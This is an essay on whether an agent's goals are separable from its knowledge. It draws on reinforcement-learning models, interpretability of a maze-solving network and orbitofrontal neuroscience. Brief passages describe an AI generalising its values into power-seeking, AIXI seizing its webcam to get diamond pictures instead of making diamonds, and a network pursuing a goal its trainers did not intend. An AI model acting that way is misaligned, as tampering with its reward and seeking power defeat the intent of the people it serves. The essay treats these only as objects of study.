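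Learning might also change what an agent wants. Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) suggests that an agent may come to treat its values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. They rank some familiar cases differently than they did before, so by the test above their values have changed.

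Ngo describes a tension between simplicity and *conservatism*, the tendency to keep the values one has. How simple a value is depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world, so acquiring a new concept could make a new value easier to hold. An AI that valued curiosity, getting access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to see these as cases of gaining power. Conversely, an AI that values resources in general may end up valuing only money if its later training involves only money.

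This account is speculative. Ngo offers no experiment, calls it very vague, and thinks AIs may systematise their values much less than people do. Even people do this mainly in morality, and hardly anyone tries to derive their taste in food from a single principle.

### How goals survive

One reader of Wei Dai's post remarked that learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't make them harder to eat. Dai argues that this is because people never translate their values into the terms of physics. They keep their values attached to their everyday model of persons and objects, and use physics only for certain predictions. So nobody has had to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain. Dai doubts that this will still work if people can one day copy themselves or merge into group minds. Dai also doesn't think losing faith in God is much of a crisis of this kind, since the believer can keep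 the same model and change the number of gods to zero.

Gillis's *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) argues instead that people get through ontological crises because they have many partly conflicting values, some of which will survive any discovery. Gillis infers that a mind able to do pioneering science must be open to changes in its values, so it couldn't stay devoted to making paperclips. But this follows only if having such loose values is the only way through an ontological crisis. If Dai is right, people can also keep their old concepts alongside the new ones, and a machine might do the same.

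An agent that does translate its goal could look for the closest equivalent. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes someone who values warmth for its own sake and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. By default, she should value that motion as she valued heat, because they are the same thing. The translation is harder if her concept of warmth also covered chili peppers, which are hot in a different way, and harder still for a value about ghosts. Unlike heat, which exists but isn't a basic ingredient of the world, ghosts don't exist at all, so there may be nothing for the value to apply to.

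Arbital offers this as advice, not as a prediction of what agents will do. Someone who stopped caring about warmth because of the discovery would be just as consistent. A learning system therefore won't arrive at the closest equivalent merely by making its values coherent.

A commenter on Arbital's diamond article objects that the problem arises only because the programmers wrote the goal by hand into a fixed model. An agent that had learned what diamonds are from evidence could keep learning in the same way, and it would update its concept of diamond, rather than lose it, as its understanding of physics changed. This seems largely right, and it is encouraging about brains and neural networks, which learn their concepts. But it doesn't support the view that values are separate from capabilities. The goal stays on diamonds because it follows the agent's concept of diamond, so anything that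 distorted the concept would also distort the goal.

A goal about raw observations avoids the problem. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, maximises the numbers that arrive on its reward channel, and no discovery about atoms changes what those numbers are. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and any such signal is only a proxy for the changes they want. According to Arbital's article, if AIXI's goal were to receive pictures of diamonds through a webcam, it would probably arrange for something to seize the webcam and show it those pictures. The goal would still be well defined whatever the agent learned about physics, but it would give the agent no reason to make a diamond.

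## Agents that store their goals apart and agents that do not

The hypothetical diamond maker's goal could lose its meaning when physics advanced because its programmers had stored the goal separately from its world-model. Many agents that learn by trial and error have no such division. Some store only how much reward each action has brought, with no separate record of their goal or their actions' effects. What an agent stores limits which parts of it an experimenter can change separately, so differences between learning methods matter to whether values and capabilities are separate in structure.

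### Three ways of choosing

In a simple example, an agent enters a small building and can go Left or Right. Left leads to two doors, a and b, which open into rooms a and b. Right leads to room c. Room a holds a reward of 10, room b holds nothing, and room c holds a reward of 5. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, set out the mathematics of three methods that the agent could use here. With any of them, it can learn to go Left and open door a.

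A *planner* stores two things: the probability P(s′|s,u) that action u in situation s leads to situation s′, and the reward R(s′) for arriving there. When it has to choose, it works out what each action is worth:

Q(s,u) = Σ P(s′|s,u) × [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′,u′)]

The sum runs over the situations that might come next, and "max" picks the best action u′ available there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, but the building is small enough that we can set γ to 1. Going Left earns nothing immediately and then the better of 10 and 0, so it is worth 10. Going Right is worth 5. The planner is a *factored agent*, which stores its goals, world-model and planning routine separately and combines them when it acts.

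An agent with *cached action values* stores only the Q numbers and corrects them after each step:

Q(s,u) ← Q(s,u) + α [R(s′) + γ Q(s′,u′) − Q(s,u)]

The part in square brackets is the *prediction error*, which is the reward the agent has just received, plus what it expects from its next action, minus what it had expected before. The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the stored number. After enough practice, the agent stores 10 for Left, 5 for Right, 10 for door a and 0 for door b. It has no record that Left leads to the doors, or that Left is worth 10 because of what is in room a.

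The third method uses the *successor representation*, a stored count of the visits the agent expects to make to each place. The agent multiplies the counts by the rewards:

Q(s,u) = Σ M(s,u,s′) × R(s′)

Here M(s,u,s′) is the number of future visits to s′ that the agent expects after taking action u in situation s and then behaving as usual. Later visits count for less when γ is below 1. This agent always opens door a after going Left, so it expects one visit to room a and none to room b. Left is therefore worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

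### When the reward moves

Now someone moves the reward from room a to room b. The agent learns this by being carried into each room, where it gets 0 in a, 10 in b and 5 in c. It then returns to the entrance without having walked any of the routes since the change.

The planner puts the new rewards into its formula and values Left at 10, the larger of 0 and 10, so it goes Left, opens door b and gets 10. The cached agent still has 10 stored for Left and for door a, because it hasn't taken either action since the change. It goes Left, opens door a and gets 0. The successor agent works out that Left is worth 1 × 0 + 0 × 10 = 0, so it goes Right and gets 5.

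The successor agent chooses wrongly at the entrance even though its stored reward for room b is correct, at 10. If it were placed in front of the two doors, it would open b. But it learned what usually follows Left when it had no reason to open door b, so its counts reflect its earlier goals as well as the layout of the building.

Other changes divide the agents into different groups. For example, the reward in room a might disappear. Or someone might brick up door a but leave the original rewards in place, and the agent might discover this by trying the door, without starting from the entrance.

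| Change | Planner | Successor agent | Cached agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward in room a disappears | Right, gets 5 | Right, gets 5 | Left, gets 0 |
| The reward moves from a to b | Left, gets 10 | Right, gets 5 | Left, gets 0 |
| Someone bricks up door a | Right, gets 5 | Left, gets 0 | Left, gets 0 |

An experimenter who tried only the first change would conclude that the successor agent keeps its goals apart from its knowledge as cleanly as the planner does. In one way it does, since anyone can edit its rewards and leave its counts alone. But its old goals have already shaped the counts, so the edit doesn't always produce sensible behaviour. Separation in structure therefore comes in degrees. The cached agent, which has the least of it, fails with both new rewards and new obstacles, much like Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice. (Russek and colleagues suggest that the dorsolateral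 striatum, the region whose silencing made those mice flexible again, holds cached values.)

The degree of separation can also vary within one agent. Russek and colleagues simulated a successor agent that replays remembered steps while it rests and updates its counts as though it had chosen the best action each time. After 10,000 replayed steps, it handled a moved reward as well as a planner. With too little replay, it again failed when rewards moved or routes were blocked, though it still coped when an old reward changed.

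### People in the same test

In a separate experiment in 2017, Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people choose the way the successor agent does. They recruited 115 people online to collect rewards in the rooms of a castle, and kept the 88 who had learned the right choices by the end of training. A first choice led to one of two middle rooms, and a second choice led from there to a final room with a reward. After 39 training trials, each participant had nine trials that started beyond the first room, then made a single choice from the first room. Everyone went through four versions of this, which differed in what changed, if anything, during the nine trials.

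In one version, the rewards changed in a way that a successor agent can handle. In another, the available routes changed. In a third, a large reward appeared in a room that participants had learned to avoid, as in the door example. People switched their first choice far more often in all three versions than when nothing had changed. Compared with the unchanged version, the odds of switching were about 22 times as high in the first version, 10 times as high when the routes changed, and 12 times as high when the reward appeared in the avoided room. The last two did not differ reliably, but both were reliably lower than the first.

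A pure planner would have done equally well in all three versions, and a pure successor agent would have failed completely in two. Momennejad and colleagues got the best fit from a mixture of the two methods. The version with the neglected room rules out the possibility that people plan properly but are slower to learn about routes than about rewards, because only a reward had changed and people still did worse. In a companion experiment, 58 people watched sequences of pictures and rated the starting points. They too adjusted more to swapped rewards than to swapped routes, and they took longer to answer after the routes had changed, perhaps because some of them were working out the answer.

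The result for the neglected room has not always been replicated. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, built a larger version of the task with four routes through ten places. The 130 light drinkers who looked for cash in a virtual apartment adjusted to a reward in a neglected place as well as to any other change of reward. When the routes changed, they switched no more often than when nothing relevant had changed. They also answered faster after a change of routes than after a change of rewards, which is hard to reconcile with laborious planning of a new route.

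Musial and colleagues think the way training began may explain the result. Every participant first had to take each of the four routes once, before anyone had a favourite. Visit counts formed then would include every route equally, so they would contain little trace of the old goal. The team proposed this explanation after seeing the data, and slow learning about routes remains possible, though it fitted the choices somewhat less well. If they are right, a person's map depends less on old goals when the person explored before having a goal.

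The setting also seemed to matter. Half of the 520 participants in the full study were heavy drinkers, and half of each group played for drinks in a virtual bar instead. In the bar, both heavy and light drinkers appeared to rely more on cached values. A good deal of behavioural and neural evidence suggests that people use these counts of expected visits, but Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) point out in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that nobody knows how people learn them.

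### What separation costs

The planner always does best in the door example, but the other two agents need less computation to make a choice. The planner's formula has Q on both sides, so the planner has to work out its later choices before it can settle the present one. If every choice has two options and no routes rejoin, looking 20 choices ahead means comparing more than a million routes. The cached agent looks up one number per action. The successor agent does one round of multiplication and addition, but it needs a lot of storage, because a building with 1,000 places has a million pairs of places to keep counts for.

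Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that computational demands like these explain why trained systems are rarely divided as neatly as the planner. An agent that plans before every move has to repeat the computation each time. If it will only ever pursue one goal, or a few similar ones, it can do most of the work during training and store the result as an *amortised policy*, learned habits of action that contain the results of past planning for past goals. This makes the agent less flexible, but only in ways it would not have used.

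Full separation would also require an agent to keep any information that might matter to some possible goal, which could be almost anything. A network trained on a single reward learns only what helps it earn that reward, and changing its goal later does not supply what it didn't learn. Millidge therefore places full separation at one end of a range, and both people and current deep-learning systems somewhere in the middle.

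Several readers objected that this has little to do with the orthogonality thesis, which is about which agents could exist, not how hard they are to build. Millidge accepted that the property needed a different name and suggested "well-factoredness". The readers are right about the thesis, because cached agents trained with the reward in room a and in room b would be equally competent, like the chess tables for winning and for losing. One reader added that even a very weak version of the thesis is enough to make dangerous AI the default.

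Another reader concluded that if a system is good mainly at the goals it was trained on, a chatbot should be easy to align with friendly conversation and hard to align with seeking power, and the reverse should hold for an agent trained on long strategic games. This is a guess, but if it is right, the lack of separation between values and capabilities could be reassuring in the chatbot and alarming in the game-trained agent.

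Someone else pointed out that large models trained on human text seem able to pursue any goal that a person might plausibly have. This limits Millidge's argument more than the complaint about names does, because separation looks more efficient for an agent with many goals. An agent with a thousand goals would need a table of cached values for each one, but it could use one map for all of them.

### Models that leave out what doesn't matter

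An agent's goals can shape its world-model even if it has a separate planner. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, looks ahead using a learned model of the game. Training requires this model to predict only what matters for choosing well, such as rewards and how good a position is, so it doesn't have to reproduce the board.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) gives a theory of such systems and names MuZero as an example. The theory concerns the *Bellman update*, a basic step in planning. The agent revises its estimate of how good each situation is by looking one step ahead and adding the reward for that step to the estimated worth of the situation that follows. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and estimates, if they always produce the same revised estimates. A learner with limited capacity can then use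 the simplest model that produces the right revisions, and may perform just as well.

Suppose the building also has a room d, which is empty like room b. As long as the agent's estimates depend only on the rewards, a model that treats b and d as one room gives correct estimates. If a reward then appears in b, the planning routine still works, but the model cannot represent that the reward is in b and not in d. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents this ability to ignore what is unrelated to the task as an advantage over ordinary model-learning, which may put effort into irrelevant detail, but the advantage lasts only while the task stays the same.

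In an agent like this, values and capabilities are partly separable in structure but not in training, because the agent learned about the world and what to ignore in it from the same training. Each policy or estimate that the model must support adds a requirement, which can rule out simple models but can't make new ones acceptable. A model that serves many goals must therefore usually preserve more information about the world.

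### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent picks an action based on a goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is a kind of failure rate.

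Anyone who can question such an agent can work out from its answers how its environment behaves. For a transition whose true probability is P, the error of the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method works by offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose pushing a sticky door opens it 30% of the time. The agent gets the goal "either press the green button and then have at most k of your next 100 pushes succeed, or press the red button and then have more than k succeed". A competent agent presses green when k is well above 30 and red when k is well below. The questioner varies k and estimates the probability from the value at which the agent switches buttons, without looking inside the agent.

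For a probability of 0.3, an agent that always matches the best possible performance at depth 101 must reveal that probability to within about 0.065. If it succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the margin widens to about 0.09. Greater depth offsets a high failure rate, so an agent that is unreliable only at very long tasks must still contain an accurate model. Rare events are an exception, because an agent can be wrong about their probabilities by a large factor and still meet the standard.

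The proof assumes an environment with finitely many situations, each reachable from every other, whose rules never change. It also assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, although for agents that randomise, the proof needs a failure rate below one half. It also shows that the proof works with far fewer goals. The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

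The method was also tested on trained agents in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which badly violated the assumptions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour fits any reward function, because Richens and colleagues start with more information. They know which goal the agent has been given each time and assume that it is good at achieving that goal, so they can infer from its choices what it knows about the world.

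The theorem limits Millidge's efficiency argument. A general agent can't save effort by not learning how the world works, because its choices must encode that knowledge. But the knowledge could be anywhere in those choices. A table with an entry for every goal and every history would also contain a recoverable world model, though no single part of the table would be that model. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their agents also accept goals from outside by definition, and an agent with one lifelong goal may not need to learn things that are irrelevant to it.

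### Looking for a goal inside a network

Finding out how a trained network stores its goal requires examining the network's internals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt. It studies a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. This is a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that its trainers did not intend.

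Across about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for guessing "cheese" every time. The network was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same. So it seems to have had at least two goals, with the layout of the maze affecting which one prevailed.

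About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out roughly like the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 that tracked where the cheese was. When they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the crucial junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese.

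Redirecting the network this way worked best for places near its usual path to the top-right corner, and did not work at all for some others. Editing all 11 channels helped only slightly more than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better than either. The network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found. Even so, it was striking that they could redirect a trained network by changing one number, when nobody had designed it to have such a number.

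It is less clear that the number was part of a goal. Mini and colleagues call it a goal representation, but the same edit could have given the network a false belief about where the cheese was, while it wanted cheese as much as before. Either way, the signal for the target could change without removing the network's ability to get through mazes, so the two are partly separate in structure. To separate wanting from believing, an edit would have to make the network indifferent to cheese while it still registered where the cheese was.

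*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found plans, as well as a target, inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The network's designers had given it no world-model or planning routine, and it had learned from reward alone. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read planning-related concepts from its activations and watched plans form there. When they altered the plans, the network's behaviour changed to match. Its method resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. At about the point in training when the plans appeared, the network also began to do better when it had extra time to compute before moving.

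So a learner that starts with only rewarded habits can develop something like a planner, and the name of a training method doesn't reliably indicate what the trained system contains. But planning alone doesn't make an agent factored, because the agent must also store its goal separately. The goal in Sokoban is always to get the boxes onto the marked squares, and a network trained only on that goal could have built it into every step of its search.

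## The orbitofrontal cortex: a signal of value or a map of the task

A brain might also have its goals built into what it knows about the world. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the front of the brain, just behind the eyes, is a good place to check because researchers have linked it to both. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes two dominant theories of what it does. According to the *value theory*, its neurons represent how much each available option is worth to the animal. According to the *task-state theory*, they represent where the animal is in a task, which would make them part of its world-model. If both theories are right about the same neurons, an experimenter may be unable to change an animal's values and world-model independently, and the two would not be separable in structure.

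Neuroscientists use "value" to mean both how much an animal wants an option, inferred from its choices, and how much reward it expects. The animal's wants are evidence of its values, but expected reward is only a value function. Several disputes about the orbitofrontal cortex are partly about which of the two its neurons encode.

### Neurons that track what an offer is worth

The value theory owes much to experiments in which monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. Their choices reveal an exchange rate between the juices. In an example from Padoa-Schioppa's *Choices, Values and Neurons* (2010), one unit of the preferred juice was worth 4.1 units of the other. The rate varied with the monkey, the juices and the session, so a neuron that tracks value should respond differently from one that tracks the amount of juice. *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*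 (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006) reported neurons that tracked the amount of juice weighted by how much the monkey liked it. Some responded to the value of one particular offer and some to the value of whichever offer the monkey chose. Other neurons responded to which juice it chose.

These neurons might still have no influence on the choice. Testing this with a weak electric current is difficult because neurons that favour different juices lie side by side, so the current excites both groups. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, found two ways around this. In one experiment they showed the offers one after the other and stimulated during only one of them. In another they relied on these neurons adapting to the range of values on offer. If a juice comes in anything from zero to ten drops, a few extra spikes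 stand for more juice than if it comes in zero to two. When the two juices had different ranges, exciting both groups therefore raised the value of the juice with the wider range more, and the monkeys' choices shifted towards it. A strong current made their choices erratic instead.

In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) then tried currents of 5 to 15 microamps, well below the 25 or more used in the earlier work. The exchange rate between the juices didn't change, but choices became noisier, only when the current came during the second offer. A monkey can't compare two offers until it has seen both, so the team concluded that the region also helps to compare values.

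### A map of the task

A *task state* is a position in a sequence of events, which the agent may have to remember or infer rather than see. Knudsen and Wallis (2022), in *Taking stock of value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, give the example of someone at an empty restaurant table, who should ask for the menu before the meal and the bill after it, though the table looks the same both times. Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space*, proposed that the orbitofrontal cortex's special role is to distinguish states that look alike.

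Wilson and colleagues supported this with simulations of old experiments on monkeys. In one experiment, food was always on the same side, left or right, until the monkey chose correctly 90% of the time. Then the food moved to the other side. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex learned the original side as quickly as other monkeys but were slower after each swap. The simulation reproduced this with a single rule for learning cached action values. The simulated healthy monkey had two states, "food on the left" and "food on the right", and stored separate values for each. After a few swaps, it could change sides by switching states, without unlearning anything. The simulated damaged monkey had only one state, so it had to unlearn its old preference every time.

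The contrast was starker in a task where the food was always on the side the monkey had not chosen last time. With a five-second delay between choices, healthy monkeys reached about 90% correct, while monkeys with the damage were still at chance after 2,000 trials. The monkeys with the damage could learn the task when there was no delay. This suggests they could still learn what was worth choosing, as long as they didn't have to remember which state they were in.

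The simulations also show that a fault in a world-model can easily look like a fault in values. A monkey that has lost only the ability to tell two situations apart may keep reaching for the side that used to be rewarded, and so seem to have an outdated desire.

Schuck and colleagues looked for such a map in people by showing them overlapping pictures of a face and a house. Participants judged the age of one of the two, and had to switch to judging the other whenever the age changed. This required keeping track of 16 states, and the researchers designed the task so that no state was consistently more valuable than another. Only one region's activity in the brain scans let a decoder recover all the hidden information needed to tell the states apart, and people whose states it decoded more accurately did better at the task. Barack places this region in the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex,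 whereas Knudsen and Wallis place it just beside the orbitofrontal cortex. They add that scanners often lose signal in the orbitofrontal cortex, so failing to find the map elsewhere in it is only weak evidence that the map isn't there.

### What damage spares

Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex still have normal preferences among foods, according to Knudsen and Wallis, which suggests that the region doesn't store what an animal wants. Barack reviews studies in which monkeys with this damage learned which objects went with rewards as well as other monkeys did, and remembered pairings they had learned before the damage. But they often fail at revaluation. After eating their fill of a favourite food, they continue to pick the object that earns more of it.

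Value theorists have responded by defining the region's job more specifically. Padoa-Schioppa distinguishes the values that guide a choice from those that drive learning, and considers evidence about learning irrelevant to his theory. Murray and colleagues separated updating a value from using it. When they temporarily shut down the rear of the central orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys ate their fill of one food, the monkeys later kept choosing that food. Shutting it down only after the meal had no such effect. The front part showed the reverse pattern, with monkeys continuing to choose the food only when the shutdown came after the meal. The rear part seems to register that a food has become less attractive, and the front part seems to use this information in the choice.

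Lesion studies also challenge the task-state theory. More recent studies have found that monkeys with orbitofrontal damage adapt normally when the rewarded and unrewarded choices are swapped, which was the theory's classic case. Older operations may have done more harm because they could also cut nerve fibres passing through the region. Baxter and colleagues gave monkeys a task that seems to require a map of the task. To earn a reward, a monkey had to choose pictures from one set four times in a row. It could then earn another by choosing from a second set once, before going back to the first. Nothing on the screen showed which set a picture belonged to or which stage the monkey had reached. Monkeys that had learned the task before extensive orbitofrontal damage did as well afterwards as healthy ones.

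### Inferring a value and remembering one

A more specific proposal is that an animal needs the region to work out what something is worth from what it knows. Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012), in *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, tested this in rats using *sensory preconditioning*. A rat first learns that one neutral cue, A, comes just before another, B. Later, B comes before food. Finally, the experimenter presents A alone. The rat has never received food after A, so if it looks for food, it has presumably reasoned from A to B and from B to food.

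Jones and colleagues found that rats needed the orbitofrontal cortex to respond to A in this way, but not to respond to B, for which they had a cached value. They found the same difference in learning. *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions* (2020) reports that magnetic stimulation in people also disrupted choices based on inferred outcomes, but not choices based on experience. In the example of the building with three rooms, the region seems to matter for the kind of choice the planner makes, but not for the kind made by the agent with cached action values.

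The orbitofrontal cortex also seems to do more than add values to a finished map of the task. In *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, Sadacca, Wied and colleagues (2018) recorded neurons there in rats during the first stage of the procedure. The neurons picked up the link between A and B before either was associated with food. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) silenced the region during that stage, and the rats could not make the inference later. The rats had failed to learn a fact about the world at a time when there was no reward to value.

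### Values for learning and values for choosing

Most tasks can't show whether a value signal helps an animal to choose or to learn, because the animal chooses an option and then learns about the same option. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) separated the two by having rats choose between one pair of holes and learn about another pair. A rat first poked its nose into one of two choice holes, which opened one of two outcome holes. Each choice had a usual outcome hole, which opened 80% of the time; otherwise the other one opened. The rat had to go to whichever had opened. One outcome hole delivered water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every so often.

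The team recorded 477 neurons or small clusters of neurons in six rats. About 36% tracked the value of the outcome hole the rat was visiting, while only 7% tracked the difference in value between the two holes it could choose. In nine other rats, silencing the region while the rat was at the outcome hole made its next choice less well planned. Silencing it between that visit and the next choice had no such effect.

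After silencing, the latest reward influenced the rat's next choice as much as ever, but the rewards from the two visits before it had less influence. If a rat corrects its estimate for an outcome hole after each visit, much as the cached agent corrects its stored numbers, the old estimate contains what the rat learned on earlier visits. This pattern would therefore arise if the latest reward reached the learning process but the old estimate did not. Miller and colleagues concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies the expected reward to a learning process elsewhere in the brain.

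That makes the orbitofrontal signal a value function, and it may be only a belief that water is likely, which is even further from a want. The only reward in the task was a fixed drop of water, so, as Miller and colleagues point out, the neurons could have been signalling that water was likely without representing worth on any abstract scale.

In tasks more like the monkeys' juice choices, silencing the region has had very different effects in rodents. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that silencing the inner part of the region did not change what rats chose, although it disrupted another behaviour in the same animals, which showed that the silencing worked. Earlier work on the outer part had also found no change in rats' choices. Yet Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic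 choices in mice*, found that silencing the region made mice's choices between juices erratic, and Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed the region for such decisions. Familiarity with the choice may explain some of the disagreement. In a study summarised in *Hot Off the Press* (2020), from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, the region was necessary for estimating preferences when the choice was new, but not once it was established.

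### Whether the brain has a common scale of value

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains usually compute value in the sense of a single number for each thing, on one scale that covers apples, cars and free time. They accept that a brain can work out such a number when it has to. But most people can choose between an orange and a car without calculating a value for either, and shoppers who spend a long time choosing a brand of tuna seem bad at weighing time against money.

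Hayden and Niv argue that a neuron whose firing rises with value need not be signalling value. Better rewards also attract more attention, provoke more vigorous movement and cause more surprise. In an experiment with only three or four options, neurons that signalled only which option was present would sometimes fire most for the best one by chance. In an early study of monkeys, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Other studies have found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv say that in most results the responses depend on the alternatives. Such a signal looks more like the result of comparing the options than an input to that comparison.

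Hayden and Niv also base their doubts on behaviour. People's preferences change with how an experimenter asks about them, and a person may consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single scale could produce. Hayden and Niv follow the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who proposed that people construct their preferences when asked.

An agent can learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. If four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, an agent that strengthens its tendency to repeat any action that turns out better than expected may end up always taking the third, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves perfectly, but nobody could tell from those strengths that the fourth action is just as good or that the second beats the first. Hayden and Niv think people often learn like this. In one experiment, people learned which of two rewarding options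 was rewarded more often and which of two punishing options was punished less often. When later offered the poorer rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, which was worth less but had been the right choice in its original pair.

If Hayden and Niv are right, much of what animals and people favour is stored as learned habits of choice, like an amortised policy. The brain may then have no part that holds their values and could be edited without changing the rest.

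Padoa-Schioppa had already answered an earlier version of this argument, in which a chooser compares options on whichever feature differs most and never adds up a total. In *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions* (2015), he replied that this can't work for apple juice and orange juice, because flavours can't be ranked from lower to higher as probabilities can. The chooser can compare them, he argued, only by how much it values each. This is a good objection to comparing options feature by feature, but a weaker one to a directly learned policy, which could choose without comparing flavours.

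In a later interview on the BJKS Podcast (*Camillo Padoa-Schioppa*), he said there was no doubt that brains compute values and represent them explicitly. He granted that finding a value signal doesn't show that it takes part in the decision, which is why the stimulation experiments matter so much to him. Those experiments show that activity in the region influences choices, at least in monkeys choosing between juices, so Hayden and Niv's worry about mere correlation doesn't apply to them. But the current could have strengthened a monkey's preference for one juice without changing a value on a common scale. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on such a scale, they should respond the same way to two stimuli that each promise 0.1 ml of juice, shown together for the first time, as to one stimulus that promises 0.2 ml. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had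 tried this test.

### Putting values on a map held elsewhere

Knudsen and Wallis try to reconcile the two theories. They suggest that the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, represents the states of a task and how one leads to another. In their account, the orbitofrontal cortex then uses the location of the reward to calculate how good each state is. This would explain why Baxter's monkeys could do their task without the orbitofrontal cortex. The task was complicated, but the value of each state never changed, so the monkeys didn't need to recalculate it.

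They also cite a double dissociation from a card-sorting task in which monkeys had to discover a rule that changed without warning. In their reading, damage to the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex made it hard to keep the task's structure in mind, while orbitofrontal damage made it hard to update values quickly after each result. Such evidence would favour separation in structure, with a map in one place and values in another. But both kinds of damage lead to poor use of a rule, and Barack counts similar lesion results from the same task as support for the task-state theory.

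The rats that could not learn that A comes before B are harder to explain this way. If the orbitofrontal cortex only attached values to a map, the rats should have been able to learn this order without it, using the hippocampus. A brain-imaging study, *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference* (2020), found that both regions learned such neutral pairings in people, though only the orbitofrontal cortex carried information about the outcome to expect. So the two regions probably divide the work only partly, with the orbitofrontal cortex holding some of the map as well as the values.

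### Two quantities in the same neurons

Even if values and a map of the task share every neuron in a region, the brain could still keep them separate. For example, two neurons could each fire 20 times a second, plus once for each drop of juice on offer. When the task is in state A, the first would fire two more times a second and the second two fewer. In state B, these changes would be reversed.

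| Drops | State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 24 | 20 | 44 | 4 |
| 6 | A | 28 | 24 | 52 | 4 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 24 | 44 | −4 |
| 6 | B | 24 | 28 | 52 | −4 |

Each neuron's firing depends on both value and state. If neuron 1 fires 24 times, there could be two drops in state A or six in state B. But the sum of the two neurons' firing depends only on the juice, and the difference depends only on the state. Destroying either neuron would damage both signals, so a lesion study would wrongly suggest that value and state are inseparable. Raising both neurons' firing by the same amount would change only the value signal. The sum and the difference are two *dimensions* of the neurons' joint activity. In a larger population, each dimension is a different weighted sum of many neurons' firing.

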